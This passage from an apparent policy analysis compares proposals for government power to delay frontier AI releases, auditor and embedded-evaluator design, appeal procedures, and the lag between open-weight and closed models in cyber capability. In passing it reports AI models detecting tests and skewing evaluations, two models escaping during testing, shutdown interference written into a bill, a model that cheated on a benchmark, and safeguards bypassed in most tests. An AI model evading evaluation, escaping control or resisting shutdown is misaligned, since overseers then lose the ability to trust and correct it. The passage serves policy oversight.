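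The FRONTIER Act handles company size better. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, but its emergency power applies to frontier model developers of any size. This is a good answer to the capture objection as it concerns startups, because a small company avoids most of the paperwork but officials can still stop a dangerous model.

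The proposals also differ on when the power begins. Just Security's would let the regulator intervene only when a developer wants to make a model broadly available, so that officials cannot interfere with training and research. That power would not have covered OpenAI's break-in to Hugging Face, because the models involved were still internal. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release, and so does Amodei's plan, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

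### Who tests the models

Just Security suggests giving the power to delay a release to the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, CAISI would evaluate models and CISA would supply information about threats; the Commerce bureau that handles export controls could restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. Sexton is open to either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likewise accepts either an agency like the one that certifies aircraft or authorised private testers.

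Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test frontier models well, though a common objection is that government lacks the expertise. Governments also have resources that companies don't. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. Government mainly lacks staff and money, which Congress could supply more easily than a developer could obtain classified intelligence. Sexton agrees that CAISI's $15 million is too little and asks for at least $100 million a year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a similar worry about the new under secretary.

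The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the report first. The IVO must also describe any limit on what it could examine. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

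These reports may not coincide with releases, since a developer could launch a model a month after one report and five months before the next. The bill partly addresses this by requiring an extra report within seven days if the IVO decides that a new capability has overturned its earlier conclusions. But Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone, public or private, to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

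The developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless somebody can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. In the earlier example, a lenient report cost the licensed auditor $6 million on average and an honest one $4 million. Immunity would remove most of the $1 million that came from lawsuit risk, so the honest report would be only slightly cheaper.

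Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for the least demanding evaluator. The company, which would itself be subject to the rules it proposes, suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Evaluators could be paid from a common industry fund. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports this combination. Anthropic presents these steps as options, though, and would require only that each developer regularly engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer.

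Testing a powerful model on real programs can put that software at risk, because the tester may end up with a list of unpatched flaws. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an attack tool that the NSA had built around a flaw in Windows. Other attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it.

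A release review can avoid building a collection of unpatched flaws. Testers can measure most of a model's skill by using simulated networks and flaws that maintainers have already patched. If the model finds a new flaw, they can send it straight to the maintainers and keep only the score. Sexton wants reviewers to consult intelligence agencies. This would help reviewers learn about attackers, but it makes it more important to write down who may see an unpatched flaw. Anthropic would require testers with access to unprotected models to maintain security in proportion to the damage a theft could do.

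### What embedded evaluators can see

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are meant to have nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's have begun work. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as wanting them to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether the company follows them.

An outside tester normally receives a finished model and has a few weeks to question it. The results may be misleading if the model can tell that it is being tested. An evaluator embedded in the company could compare them with logs of the model's ordinary work for the company's engineers, where it is less likely to detect a test. The evaluator could also learn that the company had trained the model on tasks very similar to those in the official tests, that engineers had seen strange network traffic two months earlier, or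 that the safety team had advised against the launch.

A test of the finished product can also miss selective reporting. Suppose a developer builds 20 filters, each of which really blocks 95% of attacks, and tests each on a different set of 200 attacks. Their scores will vary by luck, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 97.5%. If the developer reports only that result, the filter will appear to let through half as many attacks as it really does. An embedded evaluator would know about the other 19 results.

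Embedded evaluators may have less access than promised. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to restrict copying but a poor one to withhold test results. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO must disclose any limit on its access would also suit embedded evaluators.

Someone who spends months in an office may also come to see its staff as colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced this problem with its resident inspectors, who have offices at nuclear plants. It pays them itself and moves them after at most seven years. AI evaluators could likewise serve fixed terms, be paid from a public or pooled fund, and have to wait before taking a job at the company. Anthropic suggests the pooled fund and the waiting period as options for evaluators generally, and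 would leave evaluators mostly free to publish their concerns, except for confidential information. A statute could also bar a company from removing an evaluator without the agency's consent.

Resident inspectors did not prevent the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so access alone does not guarantee safety. Embedded evaluators are most useful for supplying evidence to whoever decides on a release. If they also made the decision, the company would have more reason to hide information from them.

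### What finding justifies a delay

The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". It uses the same scale of harm as California's law but defines the possible causes more broadly. One of them is help in developing or releasing a cyber weapon, if that help is not otherwise publicly available. The attack in the earlier ransomware example, which the gang directed itself, would probably meet this definition but probably not California's. Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among its four risks but recommends a definition of catastrophic risk like California's, so its framework may also leave out such attacks.

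The phrase "not otherwise publicly available" would also require a tester to compare the new model with others and show what it adds to what attackers can already get. The public case against Fable 5 did not include that comparison, and several weaker models could write the disputed exploit.

The bill uses a different standard for audits. An IVO assesses whether the developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to asking whether B > L in the earlier notation. If B were $1 billion and L were $2 billion, an auditor could report that the model fails, but the secretary could not suspend it unless the danger was present or impending. If B were $3 billion, the model would pass even if hospitals bore the whole $2 billion of expected harm.

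The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident, so officials could not use it to delay a first release. An incident can be unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, a model's interference with a shutdown, or a loss of control. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to the escape of two OpenAI models. But that escape began during structured testing, and the bill excludes anything that happens within such testing. A court might decide that the test ended when the models got out. The sponsors could avoid the argument by adding that rule to the bill.

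The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before officials suspend public access to a model that people are already using. That standard is sensible for withdrawing a service that hospitals may depend on, but it would not work before release, because the model could not yet have caused any harm.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. A developer therefore could not prevent the agency from acting by withholding evidence. But the framework refers to models "as deployed", and the remedies it lists are fines, a ban on further models and, in extreme cases, limits on existing ones. Read literally, it might not allow the agency to stop the first dangerous model from being released.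 Amodei's June essay is clearer that officials should be able to block the model itself.

A finding also has to restrain the officials who make it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary appoints the under secretary for AI security and must consult that official, but can overrule them. A president who wanted to punish a company would therefore need to persuade only the secretary. The Atlantic Council's division of labour offers more protection, because officials could not restrict a model until CAISI's technical staff had put a finding in writing. Anthropic would go further and bar the agency it proposes from acting on its own view of the risk, so the agency could act only on listed violations. The drawback is that officials who spotted a danger the evaluator had missed would have to find an evaluator who agreed.

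### How long a delay lasts and who hears an appeal

A delay with no end date would give officials the leverage that Loesel fears. Several of the proposals therefore set limits.

| Proposal | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | A published process for appealing or narrowing an order |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 for a final one, renewable with a new finding | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court |
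| AI Kill Switch Act | None stated | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Anthropic | A set period for emergency measures, unless a court upholds them | Fast court review, or a rule that the agency must sue first |

Hassabis's plan includes a review of up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but this is time for testing, not a penalty for failing. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would stop a company from using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and would not in itself delay the model's release to customers.

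Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days from a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the department then has 30 days to decide. The secretary must show the developer the evidence and justify the order. If the developer asks on the last day and the department takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. Together the two orders can last 135 days. The secretary can renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a finding based on the facts at that date.

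Under the bill, a court cannot normally review a provisional order until a final order follows. This is a serious gap, because an official could suspend a rival's model for 45 days during its most valuable launch period and then let the order lapse, without a judge ever deciding whether the evidence was good enough. The secretary could not suspend the model again without materially different facts, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. Even so, a judge should be able to hear an urgent challenge in the first week.

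The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. This would make a repeat of June much less likely, though officials might still cite a different reason, such as ordinary espionage, and return to export controls.

Only developers can appeal under these bills. If officials approve a model too easily, a hospital that depends on the affected software has no right to object, even though the release may harm it more than a delay would harm the developer. A statute could let outsiders submit evidence during the review and require officials to answer the main points in writing. But letting every objector stop the release would recreate the problem of too many vetoes.

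### Free-speech limits on licensing

Because of the First Amendment, American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film-licensing system. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof, act within a short fixed period, and go to court for a prompt decision if it wants to block a film.

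It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects frontier models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas, but accepted that the government may have good reason to regulate what code does. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a Florida judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A developer could still argue that refusing it permission to offer a model restricts its own speech, its users' speech or both.

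The government would have its strongest case if the law concerned what a model can do, such as breaking into a hospital's network, rather than the opinions it expresses. Amodei would limit the blocking power to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An official who delayed a model because of its answers about immigration would exceed the authority granted by such a law and violate the Constitution. A cybersecurity rule could still cover a security researcher's explanation of an attack, so a narrow order against working exploits would be safer than one against "harmful information".

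Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to sue comes closest to the procedure in *Freedman*. The FRONTIER Act sets fixed periods and puts the burden of proof on the secretary, but its bar on early court review is a weakness. The bar exempts claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A developer that objected only to how officials had used the power against its speech might not qualify.

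### Who may use the model during a delay

Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access before the public. The FRONTIER Act would permit this, since an order can apply to particular users, purposes or channels, but would not require it. A hurried official could therefore shut out defenders along with everyone else, as happened with Mythos 5 in June. A better rule would keep access open to vetted defenders unless officials find a specific danger, such as a stolen account or a participant leaking exploits.

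Access does little for a rural hospital that has nobody to run the model. Anthropic recommends public money for visiting engineers, shared regional security centres and managed services for operators such as regional hospitals, water companies and rural electricity cooperatives. A shared centre could scan the software that hundreds of hospitals use and send them only the fixes, so fewer people would handle a dangerous tool. The agency should publish its criteria for access and hear complaints from organisations it turns down, which Project Glasswing did not offer.

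More access also produces more vulnerability reports. Anthropic wants CISA and similar bodies funded to handle 10 to 100 times the present number of disclosures, with a turnaround of under seven days. Without similar capacity, defenders could use a delay to find flaws but would not have time to fix them.

### An invented review from notice to release

The following case is fictional, including the developer, its model Heron, the test results and all the dates. The procedure combines rules from several proposals, and most of the deadlines that apply after testing come from the FRONTIER Act.

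| Date in 2028 | What happens | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer gives notice of a general release on 1 April and hands over its risk assessment | Hassabis's 30-day window, made compulsory |
| 6 March | Sixty software makers and maintainers get access, along with five shared centres serving 400 hospitals and 900 water companies | Sexton and Anthropic |
| 30 March | Randomly assigned testers and embedded evaluators report | Anthropic |
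| 31 March | Officials publish a written finding and suspend general release for up to 45 days | FRONTIER Act, with a finding earlier than it requires |
| 7 April | The developer asks for a hearing | FRONTIER Act |
| 28 April | The hearing officer upholds the order in part | FRONTIER Act |
| 30 April | Officials issue a final order, which would expire on 29 July | FRONTIER Act |
| 5 June | A federal judge lets the order stand | FRONTIER Act |
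| 12 June | The developer submits a new filter and asks officials to lift the order | FRONTIER Act |
| 24 June | Officials lift the order after a retest | FRONTIER Act, which allows 14 days |
| 26 June | The developer releases Heron to the public | |

The testers find two ways round Heron's filters within six hours. With the filters bypassed, Heron completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in seven of ten attempts, against one in ten for the best model already on sale. The embedded evaluators add that the developer tried 20 filters and reported only the best score. Testers send the new flaws that Heron finds directly to the maintainers, and the published finding describes the danger but not the methods.

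At the hearing, the developer shows that, for one of the two routes, models already on sale give the same help as Heron. The hearing officer removes that part of the finding and upholds the rest. An association of hospitals also gives evidence, though neither bill would guarantee it the right to do so. It asks officials to keep the order until its members have installed the most urgent patches. A group of small software companies asks for an earlier release because they need the model for ordinary programming.

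The FRONTIER Act's penalties give the developer good reason to obey. Defying the order for 84 days could cost it up to $840 million, nearly three times the $300 million cost of a delay in the earlier example. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also face up to ten years in prison.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much the delay reduces exposure. If a flaw takes 120 days to repair everywhere and each side finds it on the day it gets Heron, defenders start on 6 March and attackers on 26 June. The defenders' head start is 112 days, so exposure lasts eight days. If Heron had gone on sale on 1 April as planned, the head start would have been 26 days and the exposure 94. A delay can be worse than no delay if it also keeps defenders out. If the order had done that, both sides would have started on 26 June and exposure would have lasted the full 120 days.

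The formula leaves out the burden on ordinary programmers, who wait 86 days for a better tool. If another developer released an equally capable model on 1 May, the defenders' head start would end after 56 days and exposure would rise to 64. Officials would then have to ask whether Heron still added to the danger. If it did not, the FRONTIER Act would require them to lift the order.

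## Foreign developers and openly released models

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the delay the same day. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent the two weeks on safety tests with vetted security partners and then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

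Sceptics of both self-regulation and regulation had predicted something like this. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and less than five months later a company outside American law openly released a model with some of the same skills. If that always happens, they argue, a careful company only loses customers, and a national law only handicaps the companies that obey it. Neither self-regulation nor a national law can keep a capability out of circulation for good. But the main purpose of holding a model back is to give defenders time, so the strength of the sceptics' objection depends on how much time defenders get.

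### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the Chinese model conducted for Anthropic. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a further experiment with a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Using public information about two known flaws, the smaller model built a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

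Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to present an open rival as dangerous. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Results from the security company Irregular were less alarming. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate Irregular tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to match Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but to be well behind the best closed models at carrying an attack through a whole network.

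The closed models had also improved by August. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, in which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These percentages are much higher than Anthropic's success rates because the benchmark also gives credit for partial progress. For instance, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing any exploit. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 finished 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 finished 247.

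### Estimates of the lag

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. They usually find the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and count the months between the two releases. The estimates below come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI); CAISI; The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, which summarises work by Lyptus Research; and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

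| Source | Open models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Its own set of cyber evaluations | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | How long a task takes a human expert | 5.7 months |
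| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI, its index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

All of them fall between four and seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has probably shortened.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the general gap by almost half, possibly because developers train with public tests in mind. Irregular also found that in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined, the model had drawn on open-source code it remembered from training, so it may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar code than those runs suggest.

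### What the lag leaves of a head start

Mythos Preview reached its first outside partners by 7 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, 143 days later. Under the head-start formula, a flaw that takes 120 days to repair would have had no exposure if a partner found it on the first day. The utilities and hospitals that Anthropic invited on 2 June had 87 days, which leaves 33 days of exposure for the same flaw. These figures assume that attackers had nothing comparable before August, which is optimistic because Kimi K3 was already available and some attackers may have got past the safeguards on closed models.

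Repairs were slower than that. About 60% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch in early November, two months after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic's restraint had given maintainers time to make repairs, but they could not make full use of it.

The lag also limits how long a government can usefully delay a closed model. The FRONTIER Act's two suspension orders could together last 135 days, slightly more than the shortest estimate of the lag. A renewal after that might keep a model from paying customers even though attackers could already download a similar one.

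### Controls before publication

A government has the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. It can require tests first, but only from developers within its reach. The United States can also try to slow foreign developers by denying them computing power. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 anyway, and the lag shortened while the controls were in place. That does not prove the controls failed, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. The controls work only if they cover rented computing as well as exports, since a developer can use chips in another country's data centre without importing any.

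Controls on model weights have so far targeted closed models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. American export rules generally don't apply to published software, so an order like the one against Fable 5 would achieve little against a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

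### Controls after publication

One such chokepoint is the computing power needed to run the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed with its safeguards removed would take an enormous amount. This is true for a home user, because the model's 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly ten times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. But one server with eight data-centre chips can hold the model, and a criminal group can rent or break into one. Cloud companies that check their customers' identities and close accounts used for attacks can therefore limit how many attacks a group runs at once. They are less likely to stop a single careful attack, especially if the smaller Flash version is good enough to carry it out.

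Lawmakers could also require hosting services that distribute model weights to hold back a new model until somebody has tested it, or to remove copies whose safeguards a user has stripped out. This would inconvenience amateurs, but copies would survive elsewhere, and attackers hardly need a modified version. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

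Other services run open models on their own machines and charge for access. Requiring them to filter requests, keep records and report abuse would be more useful, because they have the same control over their users as Anthropic has over its own. This requirement would cover everyone who finds it cheaper to pay for access than to run a server.

Faster patching works against attackers whatever model they use. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's code is open, so attackers can study a fix before the update that contains it reaches users. A head start for defenders doesn't protect against this, even if they found the flaw months earlier. Browser makers can reduce the time attackers have by publishing the code and the update closer together, and operators can reduce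 it further by installing updates sooner.

### The case for open release

Defenders benefit from open weights too. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data or a list of its unpatched flaws to a foreign company. AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw a model once users have downloaded it, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models can also cost less. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A volunteer maintainer with no budget can check code at that last price, which is also available to criminals.

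*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues on political grounds that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. If only closed models are allowed at the frontier, it warns, everyone else will depend on a few companies for a technology they cannot inspect, adapt or control, which it calls "digital feudalism". Its position allows for compulsory outside tests before release, with the results shared with bodies such as CAISI and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

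Events in 2026 strengthened half of this argument. When Fable 5 went offline in June, anyone running an open model could keep working. Anthropic's choice of about 200 organisations for Project Glasswing is also the kind of private gatekeeping the essay warns about.

The other half of the essay's argument, made in August 2025, was that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages, and it has aged badly. A month later, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that its own model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The case shows that closed models get misused too, but that their developers can detect and stop the misuse, which no developer can do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

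Whether an open release does more good than harm depends heavily on what people can already download. A second model as capable as GLM-5.3 would give attackers little that they lack and would give defenders more choice. But the first open model with a new offensive skill ends everybody's head start at once. Z.ai recognised this when it delayed its release by two weeks, but two weeks is short when a repair takes 120 days. If a new capability first appeared in an open model, and maintainers had that model only 14 days early, they would still face 106 days of exposure.

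### Countries that depend on models controlled elsewhere

A European power company that uses an American model to look for flaws in its control software can lose access if the developer changes its terms, prices or list of supported countries, pauses a release, or goes out of business. A contract can offer some protection against these events. The American government can also order the developer to stop providing the model, as it did in June, and a contract then usually provides no remedy because the developer is obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary plans for supplier failure did not cover this case. Some businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of a task. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

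An interruption like this also slows repairs. If a 19-day shutdown stops work on a flaw that would have taken 120 days to repair, the repair takes 139 days. With a 90-day head start, exposure then rises from 30 days to 49.

European organisations appear to have had less access to Mythos than American ones from the beginning. All eleven outside launch partners in Project Glasswing were based in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview, but to test the model rather than to secure software such as a hospital's. Because Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion, the public cannot tell how many European operators or public agencies it included. When Commerce partly relaxed the export order on 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but otherwise let only approved American institutions use Mythos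 5. Europeans benefited indirectly whenever an American partner patched software that they also run, but they could not direct the search for flaws towards software that matters mainly to them, such as a national health system's records system.

Building a European equivalent would be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They recommend a mixture of measures instead:

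- negotiated guarantees of access;
- computers at home on which to run models trained elsewhere;
- open-weight models as a fallback;
- computing power and expertise shared within a region;
- investment in skilled people and basic security.

Relying on open models as a fallback is also risky, because the best ones are Chinese and the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing new ones. Models already downloaded would remain usable, but they would be out of date within months.

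A guarantee of defensive access would have to come from the American government, because a developer cannot promise to disobey an export order. The Commerce Department could approve named foreign hospitals, utilities and security agencies in advance, and promise them notice and time to finish urgent repairs before any withdrawal of access. But one administration can cancel another's promise. The Biden rule on weights, which gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, lasted four months. An act of Congress or a treaty would be harder to undo. An ally could also ask to keep a copy of the model in a secure data centre on its own territory. This would protect the ally most, but it would require permission to export the weights and would create another place from which to steal them.

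Woodward and Rogoyski's comparison with satellite navigation gives Washington a reason to offer something. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Although Europe had been allied with Washington for decades, it built its own system, Galileo, because it never fully trusted American assurances. Russia and China also invested in their own systems, and the total cost was tens of billions of dollars.

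### What international agreements would bind anyone to do

When each country sets its own laws on releasing models, the most permissive country decides for the rest, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse. An international agreement could solve this problem only if it changed what a developer such as Z.ai may publish.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What they undertake | Could it stop Z.ai's next release? |
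|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | Sixteen companies, including Zhipu | To set their own risk thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them | Only if Z.ai decided to stop |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 countries, but not China | To apply agreed export controls through their own laws | No |
| US-China incident hotline, 2026 | The two governments | To communicate about incidents | No |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | G20 countries, if they agree | To support principles on human control, disclosure and checks | Only if China made it law |
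| Sam Altman's forum, proposed | Countries and companies that join | To meet common standards or risk losing access to models and markets | Perhaps, if Z.ai needed that access |

The Seoul pledge is the only one of these that already covers Z.ai's release decisions. The company still published GLM-5.3 with safeguards that outsiders could easily bypass, though doing so did not necessarily breach thresholds it had set for itself.

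The White House took steps towards the hotline in September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could be valuable if a model escaped from a laboratory and began attacking networks in the other country, because each side might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack. But it works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. In 1971 the Soviet Union and the United States, which already had a hotline, also took on a duty to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. An equivalent rule for AI would have to define which incidents count and how soon a government must report them. It still wouldn't cover the publication of a model's weights, because that is deliberate rather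 than accidental.

In a statement from his office on 30 November, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement between countries that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising place to start because the United States, China and the European Union all belong to it. But G20 declarations are not legally binding and need every member's agreement, which tends to produce general wording. The parts on disclosure and independent checks could help infrastructure operators if governments turned them into law. The outline would not require a government to delay a release, and it would not give a hospital in one country access to a model made in another.

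A narrower agreement might achieve more. The United States and China could each require their developers to give software maintainers access to any model above an agreed level of cyber capability for, say, 90 days before publishing its weights. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because the publication date is public and the maintainers would know when they got access. Z.ai has already voluntarily accepted a short delay. Chinese banks and hospitals also run Linux and other shared software, so China would benefit from the maintainers' repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might reconsider open releases if somebody used a Chinese model against Chinese interests.

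Export controls on chips are the likely obstacle to an agreement with China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, but China would probably ask for some relief from them in exchange for holding back its companies' models. Cheaper chips would help Chinese developers catch up, which would shorten American defenders' head start.
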